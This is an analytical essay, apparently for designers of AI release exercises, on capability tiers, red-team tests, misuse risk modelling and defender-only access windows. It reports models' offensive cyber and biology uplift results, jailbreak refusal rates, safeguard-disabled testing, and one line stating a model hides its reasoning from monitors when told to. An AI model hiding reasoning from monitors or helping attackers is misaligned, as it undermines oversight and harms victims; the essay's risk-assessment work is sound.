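Which users a model helps matters a great deal for trusted access, because vetting customers would probably keep out most students with bad intentions, but a funded team with recent PhDs could pass for a legitimate laboratory. Some capability labels cover both groups. According to METR, a model is "High" under Microsoft's framework if it meaningfully helps an expert make a new weapon or a moderately skilled person make a known one.

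The comparisons in the last column are a bigger problem for release exercises. They make sense if a company wants to track the total danger AI has added, but they don't measure uplift over the tools attackers already have. A model could be far above OpenAI's threshold and still offer attackers nothing new, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

A tier also doesn't specify which abilities have improved. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. Defenders can use the first ability to find and repair flaws, while the second is more useful to attackers. Most of the evidence OpenAI published for Astra concerns the first ability. For example, Astra found unknown flaws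 in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer.

Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged" because leading systems do some difficult tasks well but fail at some easier ones. GPT-6.1 Terra has the same Critical cybersecurity rating as Astra, yet it fails about half the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding on the command line, and OpenAI recommends other models for the hardest coding. Terra also costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (the chunk of text by which developers charge). An attacker who needed thousands of attempts might care more about the price than the difference in skill.

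Finally, a tier rates what a model can do with the right tools and access, which customers may not have. OpenAI's published test results for Astra came from a version for vetted defenders, not the default version. Astra, which is rated Critical, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lower rating of High, refused 59%. The more capable model may therefore be harder to misuse through OpenAI's own service. Astra is also better at hiding its reasoning from monitors when testers instruct it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Players given only the two ratings would not know about these differences.

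### Working out what a tier costs

Leaving all this out may do no harm. If the same option is best for every model in the tier, players can choose well without knowing which model they have. If different models call for different options, the tier has a cost, which the designer can estimate:

cost of the tier = min over options of E[loss, given the tier] − E[min over options of loss, given the tier]

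E is the average over the models in the tier, weighted by each model's probability. In the first term, players choose one option for the whole tier and accept its average loss. In the second, they learn which model they have before they choose. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information.

In this invented example, two models share a tier. A higher loss means more harm, and the losses include harm from attacks and from withholding a useful model.

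| | Public release | Trusted access | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 20 | 6 | 7 |

If the two models are equally likely, the average loss is 11 for public release, 5 for trusted access and 6.5 for withholding, so players who know only the tier should choose trusted access. Players who knew which model they had would release A publicly, for a loss of 2, and give B to trusted users, for a loss of 6. Their average loss would be 4, which is 1 less than that of players who know only the tier.

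If there is a 90% chance that the model is A, public release becomes the best choice, with an average loss of 3.8 compared with 4.2 for trusted access. Full knowledge of the model would lower the average loss to 2.4, so knowing only the tier adds 1.4 to the average loss.

The label, the models and the losses are the same in both cases, so the decision changed only because the mix of models inside the tier changed. A briefing that just says "Critical" doesn't give that mix. With equal odds, the extra expected loss from knowing only the tier comes entirely from restricting A when it could have gone to everyone, while at a 90% chance of A it comes entirely from releasing B to everyone. The best choice switches when the chance of A reaches 87.5%, which is also where the extra loss is highest, at 1.75.

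Two teams could therefore agree about every consequence and still choose differently because one assumed, without saying so, that most Critical models are like A. The organisers might mistake this for a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. The teams in Two Moonshots had a similar problem when they used different definitions of AGI.

The added loss from omitting detail also depends on the options players have. If they can only release the model publicly or withhold it, the added loss doubles to 2 when the two models are equally likely, because players no longer have the compromise that was acceptable for both. If public release of B had a loss of 5 instead of 20, public release would be the best choice for both models. The added loss would then be zero even though the models differ, because more detail would not improve the decision.

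The formula gives the most that a profile could be worth, because it assumes players learn for certain which model they have. Real test results are less reliable. Suppose the odds are equal and a test identifies the model correctly 80% of the time. A result pointing to A raises the chance of A to 80%, which is still below 87.5%, so players should choose trusted access whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing for this decision. A test that was right 95% of the time would reduce the average loss from 5 to 4.4. Designers should ask how reliable a result is before giving it a page of the briefing, especially in biology, where Anthropic found even a long trial inconclusive.

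This method is only as reliable as its estimates of losses. People will disagree about how to weigh a delayed medical discovery against a power cut, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Even so, filling in the table with rough guesses will often show whether a missing detail could matter. The method also assumes that the exercise is about making a good decision, but the purpose of an exploratory exercise may be to watch players struggle with a vague label.

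### Why a finer description can lead to worse decisions

In this calculation, extra information never makes players worse off on average, because they can ignore it. But this doesn't show that designers should make the profile as detailed as time allows, because the losses in the table are fixed, whereas real attackers adapt to what a company does. Researchers who write poker programs have studied the effects of simplifying a game that has an opponent.

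Many versions of poker have too many possible deals and bets for a computer to solve directly, so researchers solve a smaller game and use the resulting strategy in the full one. Sometimes they can shrink the game without losing anything. *Lossless Abstraction of Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) gives a method for merging situations that are strategically identical. If a player's only card is a king and no other cards are showing, its suit makes no difference, so the program can treat all four kings as one. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that an equilibrium of the smaller game, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, corresponds to an equilibrium of the full game. For a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion points in its tree of possible moves, they used merging to reduce the problem from about 91 million rows to 1.2 million, then solved it exactly.

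Using a tier that leaves out nothing the exercise needs resembles this kind of merging, but the condition for games is stricter because the merged situations must be interchangeable in everything that follows, including the opponent's replies. Trusted access might be the right choice for both Astra and Terra in the first turn, but by the third, attackers who had got round the safeguards could afford about ten times as much use of Terra as of Astra. An exercise that stops at the release decision could therefore treat the two models as one, but an exercise that plays out the attacks should keep them separate.

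Most simplifications lose something, but a finer one doesn't always lose less. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. They used a poker game with a six-card deck, small enough to solve completely. They solved various simplified versions and calculated how much each resulting strategy would lose to the best possible opponent in the full game. Some finer versions produced worse strategies than coarser ones, whether the added detail was in the distinctions between cards or in the choice of bets.

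This happens because the program computes the best strategy against an opponent limited to the same simplified game, who may be unable to tell two hands apart or to make certain bets. A finer description gives the program more ways to exploit those artificial weaknesses. A real opponent doesn't have them, so the strategy leaves gaps that the real opponent can exploit. Waugh and colleagues also found that refining one's own side never makes the strategy worse by this measure if the opponent in the model has all the information and moves of the full game.

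The same thing could happen in a release exercise. Suppose players receive a profile of ten hacking abilities, but the adjudicators' attackers only steal passwords or encrypt files for ransom. Attentive players will notice and concentrate their monitoring on the abilities needed for those two attacks. If the briefing had contained only the rating "Critical in cybersecurity", they might have spread their monitoring more widely and been better prepared for a real attacker.

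The poker results don't show how often this happens in exercises with people. Human players don't calculate equilibria, and they know that real attackers have more options than the scenario includes. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, whereas a release involves developers, governments, customers and rivals whose interests partly overlap. The results still provide a counterexample to the rule that more detail is always better, and a plausible explanation of how the rule fails. The danger is probably greatest when people play repeatedly under fixed rules, because they have time to learn the attackers' limits, and probably small in a single two-hour discussion. In either case, a designer with an extra week should give the attackers more options before giving the model more abilities.

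### Between a tier and a full profile

The simplest way to improve on a bare tier is to add a range and say how sure the testers are. For Astra in August 2026, the briefing could have read, "The model is possibly Critical in cybersecurity. Testers cannot rule it out and expect better evidence within a month." Those two sentences would let players consider waiting for that evidence.

The invented example shows how designers can check whether a range is narrow enough. If testers put the chance of model A between 60% and 80%, trusted access is best across the whole range, and the briefing needs no more detail on this point. If the range is 80% to 95%, it includes 87.5%, where the best choice changes. The designer then has to find better evidence or run some groups at each end of the range.

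The same check shows how precise other numbers need to be. At equal odds, trusted access remains the best choice as long as the loss from releasing B publicly is above 8, so an estimate of "somewhere between 12 and 30" is precise enough. When there is a 90% chance of A, the choice switches at 24, which falls inside that range, so the designers would need a narrower estimate.

Designers could also write a short profile containing only the abilities that could change the decision, and let the capability tier cover the rest. To pick these abilities, they can check whether the decision changes when each one is set to its lowest and highest plausible levels. This can miss abilities that matter only in combination. A model that can only find new flaws or only carry out attacks may be safe enough to release widely, but one that can do both may not be, so designers should also test pairs of abilities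 that an attacker would need to use together.

For a model like Astra or Terra, the result might be a card with five lines: whether it can find new flaws in well-protected systems, whether it can complete an attack without help, what an attempt costs, how often the public version refuses harmful requests, and what attackers can already do with other models. Each line needs a range that adjudicators can use to work out what follows a release. The card should also say which version of the model each line describes, because players might otherwise combine the hacking ability of the version for vetted defenders with the refusal rate of the public one.

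## Red-team tests of misuse and how closely they resemble an attack

The numbers on a card like the one for Astra mostly come from red-team tests. These tests have to stop short of a real attack, so each leaves something out. The designer needs to know what was left out and whether that makes the model look more or less dangerous.

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic. The last column gives the mistake a designer is likely to make by treating the result as a measure of the real risk.

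| Test | What stays fixed | What it leaves out | Likely error in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The wording and the correct answer | The user, the equipment and the practical work | Too high for novices |
| Isolated tasks | One target and one goal | Choosing a target, linking the steps, and often staying hidden | Usually too high |
| Planning exercises | The scenario, the time and the scoring scale | Carrying out the plan | Too high if a good plan counts as a likely attack |
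| Trials with novices | Everything except access to the model | Obtaining materials, joining the steps together, skilled attackers | Too high for a novice's chance of success, too low for skilled attackers |
| Simulated networks | The network, the starting point and the goal | Staff who fight back, human attackers who steer the model | Too high for well-defended victims, too low for attackers who add their own skill |
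| Real misuse | Nothing | Attacks that failed or that nobody noticed | Could be either |

### Questions and isolated tasks

In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model answers questions about problems that come up in laboratory work by picking the correct statements from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

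That score probably overstates the help a novice would get, because an expert wrote each question in the right vocabulary and included the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask. But the score could also understate the help a persistent user would get, because the test allows only one answer per question and such a user could keep asking for hours.

In cybersecurity, testers can have the model carry out hacking tasks itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's average success as 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Players who saw only an overall average would not learn that Astra had barely improved at staying hidden. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets,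 despite its perfect scores on the separate network attack and exploitation tasks.

Scores can also depend on how old the tasks are. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new tasks may be harder, or the old flaws may have been in Astra's training data. Either way, a briefing that gives players the 100% score should also give them the 39%.

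### RAND's planning study of 2024

For a while, the best-known evidence on biological misuse came from tests in which people wrote attack plans. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. According to the research report *Bioweapons*, 12 teams worked for 80 hours each. Experts scored the plans from one to nine on how feasible they were biologically and operationally.

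The teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Teams using one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher, while teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. The p-value was 0.64, which means if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

The models in the study are now several generations old, but its weaknesses are still worth knowing for anyone who runs a similar test. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the result depended partly on who was on each team, and with so few teams, one good biologist could hide the effect of a model. An additional team that specialised in getting round safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan. One team's score can't show that the model was the reason, but a release decision depends more on what the best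 attackers could do than on the average result.

Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so a plan that scored high might still have failed in the laboratory. But real attackers could learn from a failed experiment and try again, which teams working on paper could not do.

### Trials of novices with and without a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

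Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and it narrowly missed significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

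The trial by Hong and colleagues does not rule out uplift from the models, so it would be a mistake to brief players that there was none. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, this interval is compatible with a completion rate of about 2% to 17% in the group with models.

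Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A fair line for the players' card would be "Models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, and are unlikely to have tripled their chance of success."

The trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real novice would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and combine the tasks, so the completion rates overestimate a novice's chance of making a virus. The uplift estimate could be wrong in either direction, because a model might help more with organising a project than with handling cells. Participants were also inexperienced users of AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image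 to one.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they had novices work only at a computer. They set problems from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with models or without.

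Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But ten people supplied the answers to most of the tests, so the results depend heavily on how typical those ten were.

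Both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer technology can't explain the gap. The gap more likely exists because a model can answer a written problem but can't steady a user's hands or spot contamination the user hasn't noticed. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The choice of trial could therefore decide how an exercise turns out. Players in a scenario like RAND's Viral Uplift would have a much stronger case for restricting models if their briefing used the fourfold figure rather than the laboratory result. The designer should choose the trial that best matches what the simulated attackers lack. If they have skilled laboratory staff and lack only knowledge, the computer-based result is the closer match, though neither trial tested such people.

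Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices using them. When a model can do the whole task alone, a novice's poor use of it offers little protection, and cyberattacks are the clearest case.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks without human help. Its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks, and its builders did not plant a way in. The model must take administrative control of the part of the network that holds the research.

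AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

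A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win all 12 runs about one time in 20, so this result doesn't prove that the model always wins. The larger uncertainty is how the model would do against other networks, since all 12 runs were against the same one.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The result is most relevant to decisions about publishing weights or guarding them against theft, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards. For a public release through the developer's own service, the designer also needs to estimate how often attackers would get past the safeguards. That estimate can't be read directly from Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. An attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, but attempts aren't independent,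 OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and a long attack needs the model's help many times.

The test network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a bank with round-the-clock security staff many chances to notice and cut it off. The test is much closer to an attack on a small firm whose IT manager goes home at five. Players deciding on a release therefore need to know who the likely victims are, and whether those victims have the staff to use anything trusted access would give them.

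The setup error gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". For a release decision, the result is evidence about what happens once an attacker is inside, and the designer has to estimate the chance of getting in separately. That chance may be fairly high for criminals who buy stolen access. The next version of Zero Energy will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

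Some smaller conditions also made the attack easier. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Taking administrative control is only part of a harmful attack, since the attacker still has to steal or destroy something.

Other omissions made the models look less capable than they might be in real use. The models had no internet access and no human expert to steer them, and AISI thinks that better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. The network also had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that many real companies have. We can't assume that these omissions cancel out the ones that made the attack easier, because nobody knows how large either effect is.

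Zero Energy also had no group of human attackers working without a model, so it measures what the models can do but not how much they add to what people can do without them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure gives a partial comparison. If attackers could already use that model or a similar one, GPT-6.2 Astra would give them a new ability to attack networks like this one on their own. Skilled human teams might already have had that ability, but they would probably have cost far more than Astra's median run, which cost $168.

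Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A release exercise could include a card with the finding that the model is almost certain to take over a small, undefended network once inside, but that its chances of getting in and of beating a security team are unknown.

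### Evidence from real misuse

Real attacks involve defenders and mistakes that tests omit. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool in which a language model plans and carries out intrusions. Its makers built it for legitimate security testing, but criminals adopted it. *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* says the FBI described intrusions that gained privileged access in under three hours. Fastly, which published it, sells protection against such attacks.

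That shows that AI-driven attacks work against some real organisations. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and some never find out they were attacked. Investigators also can't rerun an attack without the model to see whether the criminals would have succeeded anyway.

Evidence from a model's misuse also comes too late to inform the decision to release it, but it can help with the next decision by showing what attackers already do with the models they have.

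### Turning test results into a risk estimate

A test covers at most a few parts of an attack, so somebody has to combine its results with estimates of the rest. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this with four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

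They break the chance of success into stages, such as getting in, moving through the network and causing damage. An attacker has to pass every stage, so the calculation is:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

To fill in these numbers, researchers start with estimates for attackers without useful AI and ask experts how a model would change each one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to one stage of an attack on a large company, the creation and use of malicious software. The researchers told the experts that criminals without AI had a 25% chance of passing this stage. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking problems, the experts then estimated the chance for criminals whose model could solve that problem but none of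 the harder ones.

The experts' answers came to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest problems. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. The remaining experts still disagreed widely.

In the larger study, nine experts estimated ten factors in a ransomware attack on a small business, at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. This four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence, according to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

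To reflect the uncertainty in the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave. It multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. Repeating this process many times produces a spread of possible figures.

For the ransomware attack, a few very bad outcomes raised the average harm so much that it exceeded three-quarters of the simulated results. A briefing that gives players a "typical" loss would therefore understate the expected loss, and a team that worries mostly about disasters needs to see the upper end of the range.

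Small changes in several factors also compound. If a hypothetical model increased the number of attackers by 50%, attempts by 20%, the chance of success by 40% and damage by 10%, expected harm would be about 2.8 times as large. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in every one of the nine types of attack that the larger study modelled. A test that measures only the chance of success, as Zero Energy does, can therefore miss much of the added risk, although Zero Energy's figures for cost and time give the designer a basis for estimating extra attempts.

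Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions. Human experts supplied estimates only for the ransomware attack, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied them for the other eight. For ransomware, the invented experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For two types of attack, the team calculated that AI reduced the harm, a result they attribute partly to the invented experts' overly narrow ranges.

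The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions make the estimates too high for a well-guarded service. The model also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which by itself makes the estimates too low.

Murray and colleagues, like Google DeepMind, use a world without useful AI as their baseline, so the designer has to change it for a release decision. Suppose existing models have multiplied expected harm by 2.5 and the new one would raise that multiple to 3. Releasing it would add 20% to today's expected harm, even though the total would be three times what it would be without AI.

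### When stages are correlated

The stage formula is correct only if the probability for each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. People often use the average probability for each stage instead, which can make the result badly wrong.

In this invented example, half the companies under attack have weak defences and half have strong ones. An attack has three stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole attack |
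|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended company | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Strongly defended company | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average of the two companies | 50% | 50% | 50% | 36.5% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%, but the true average is 36.5%. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year and each success did $1 million of damage, multiplying the averages would give an estimated yearly harm of $125 million instead of $365 million.

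The shortcut fails because it treats the stages as independent. An attacker who has passed the first stage is probably inside a weakly defended company, and so has an 82% chance of passing the second. An attacker who has passed both has an 89% chance of passing the third. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer. This is why Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of passing a stage given success in the one before, although an expert may still forget to adjust for that earlier success.

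Correlation can also make the shortcut's answer too high. Suppose a noisy method has a 90% chance of getting an attacker in but only a 10% chance of keeping them hidden, while a quiet method has the opposite odds. If attackers use each method half the time, both stages average 50% and the shortcut gives 25%, but the true chance of getting in and staying hidden is 9% with either method.

A team can make the same error when it combines experts' estimates. If the two rows of the table were the answers of a pessimist and an optimist, averaging their answers stage by stage would again give 12.5%, while averaging their totals would give 36.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the values in each simulated result from one expert.

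Organisers who roll dice to settle attacks can wrongly treat the stages as independent. If they roll separately for each of three stages at 50%, only one attack in eight will succeed. They should first roll once to decide whether the victim is weakly or strongly defended, then use the odds for that level of defence at every stage.

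## Modelling what happens after a release

If players give their model to fifty security firms and keep it from everyone else until the autumn, adjudicators have to decide how many flaws the firms repaired, whether criminals got the model anyway, and what losses the delay caused. Red-team tests and risk estimates supply some of the numbers, but adjudicators still need a method for turning those numbers into an outcome.

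### Judgement, fixed tables and explicit models

The quickest way to model what happens after a release is to have an expert decide the result of each move. This works even for a move nobody foresaw, such as a company offering its classifiers to a rival. With a fixed table, the designer sets the possible results and their odds in advance. Under trusted access, for example, defenders might repair a critical flaw in time on a roll of 8 or more on a 20-sided die. Every group then faces the same odds, but the table doesn't explain why the threshold is 8. An explicit model calculates the outcome from its causes, such as how quickly attackers find flaws and how quickly defenders repair them. Anyone who doubts a number can change it and see whether the outcome changes. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* treats the role of chance as a separate choice, so either an expert or a model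 can work with or without dice.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces tables and judgement back to Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century military game. Its early umpires used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein also tested how much the method affects results, using 378 player actions from an exercise about the Hugging Face breach. For each action, an AI judge set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, and Epstein kept the die rolls the same throughout. Running the same judge again changed 14% to 16% of outcomes when it set the number freely, but only 3% to 6% when it adjusted the rulebook's number.

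A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight, so the overall success rate did not show most of the changes. In a release exercise, two adjudicators could let the same share of attacks succeed, but their players would learn very different lessons about the release if one allowed the attack on the power grid and the other an attack on a games studio.

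Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and human experts may be more or less consistent than AI judges. The rulebook, the most consistent method in this exercise, also set the difficulty of a roll from the player's own stated odds, so players who exaggerated their odds got an easier roll.

Explicit models take more work, and whether they are worth it depends on the exercise. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a US Naval War College forum at which Pete Pellegrino warned organisers against concentrating on adjudicated results instead of players' decisions. His advice suits an exercise about how officials reason, but a company that wants to know how long to withhold a model needs believable consequences. The forum's participants found the effects of cyber and information operations especially hard to adjudicate.

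### A game about early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision as a game. An AI company has a new model that can find and exploit software flaws. The company commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker respond as well as they can. The game lasts 48 rounds of seven days each, or about eleven months.

The company has three kinds of policy. Public release gives the model to both sides at once. A defender-only window gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker W rounds later. An embargo keeps it from both sides until the game ends, so they carry on with the previous model. The company wants the highest value of:

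company's payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per round × rounds withheld from the attacker)

Defender welfare is negative because it counts damage. The defender loses one point for each round in which the attacker exploits a completely unpatched flaw, and less as users install the patch. It also loses 0.05 points for each action it takes. In the main example, the company also loses 0.05 points for each one-week round of delay, so twenty weeks of delay count as much as one week of unrestricted exploitation of a single flaw. The company loses 1.2 points under a 24-round window and 2.4 under an embargo.

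The defender and attacker race through a series of steps. The defender finds a flaw, writes a patch, tests it and ships it. The attacker finds the flaw and writes an exploit, which it can use in every remaining round. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. After the patch ships, another ninth of users install it each round, because software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw. The attacker can also compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed, then write an exploit for users who haven't updated.

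Five rates describe each AI model. Landolt and colleagues estimated them for five models, three of which appear here.

| Chance of success per round | Used by | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Both | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit | Attacker | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turning a shipped patch into an exploit | Attacker | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
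| Writing a patch | Defender | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | Defender | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Nobody has measured these rates directly. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five invented experts: a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same benchmark results and developers' reports, then estimated the rates, giving a confidence level and reasons. The table shows the averages of these estimates.

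The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* (2026) by Lorenz and Fritz, who also helped create the game. On questions with known answers, their panels' estimates correlated with the truth at 0.91 to 0.98. That is encouraging, but estimates that were all double the true values would also correlate perfectly. Such an error would matter here, because doubling every rate would roughly halve the time each side needs, while users would install patches as slowly as before. Five personas played by one AI model may also share its mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

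### Working through the race

A step with a 31% chance of success each round takes about 1/0.31 = 3.2 rounds on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds on average to produce an exploit, while the defender needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds to ship a patch, including one round for shipping. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds, so the defender is slightly faster on average.

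The last column below uses the same rates to calculate how often the patch ships at least one round before the exploit is ready.

| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Defender finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds | 38% |
| Public release: both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 25% |
| Window: only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 49% |

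Compared with public release, the window roughly doubles the defender's chance of finishing first, but only to about half. Adjudicators who declared the defender the winner by comparing averages would make the window look much safer than it is.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to its shorter list of steps, but judging by their rates, this is only part of the reason. If both sides had GPT-4o, the defender would ship after 34.7 rounds on average, while the attacker would need 39.3 despite having fewer steps. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the rate for writing exploits rose 6.5-fold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose a little over threefold. Designers who invent a future model should therefore decide whether it improves attack or defence more, because giving both sides the same model doesn't always favour the attacker.

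This arithmetic leaves out two parts of the full game. The first is that attackers can turn a shipped patch into an exploit. With Mythos Preview, this takes about 3.4 rounds, when roughly 60% of users still haven't installed the patch. The second is that attackers who are still working on their exploit when the window closes then speed up. If the window lasted 12 rounds, this would apply to 36% of attackers with Opus 4.6.

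### What the full game finds

A computer solves the full game backwards from the last round and finds the best play for both sides under every policy. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, both sides got faster and the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but defender welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

The best policy for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is a 24-round window when there are two flaws. Compared with public release, it reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves defender welfare by 3.48 points. After subtracting 1.2 points for delay, the company is 2.28 points better off.

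To test this, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four upgrades, based on the panel's averages and disagreements. A defender-only window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the move to Mythos Preview and lowest for the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose rates are so close that random draws would often make the newer model worse at something. For instance, Opus 4.6 would be worse at testing patches in about 45% of draws.

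The random draws behind these percentages varied only the abilities of the AI models and kept the rest of the game fixed, including the delay cost and the list of policies. The percentages are therefore not the chance that a window is the right policy. A company that lost much more than 0.05 points per week of delay might do better with a shorter window or none.

Increasing the number of flaws from one to two lengthens the best window for Mythos Preview from 12 rounds (84 days) to 24 rounds (about 168 days), but the best type of policy stays the same. One flaw is therefore enough detail for players choosing between public release, a window and an embargo, but too little for players choosing how long the window should last. Landolt and colleagues limited the game to three flaws because the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so even the 24-round result may depend heavily on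 that limit.

### Comparing the game with real repairs

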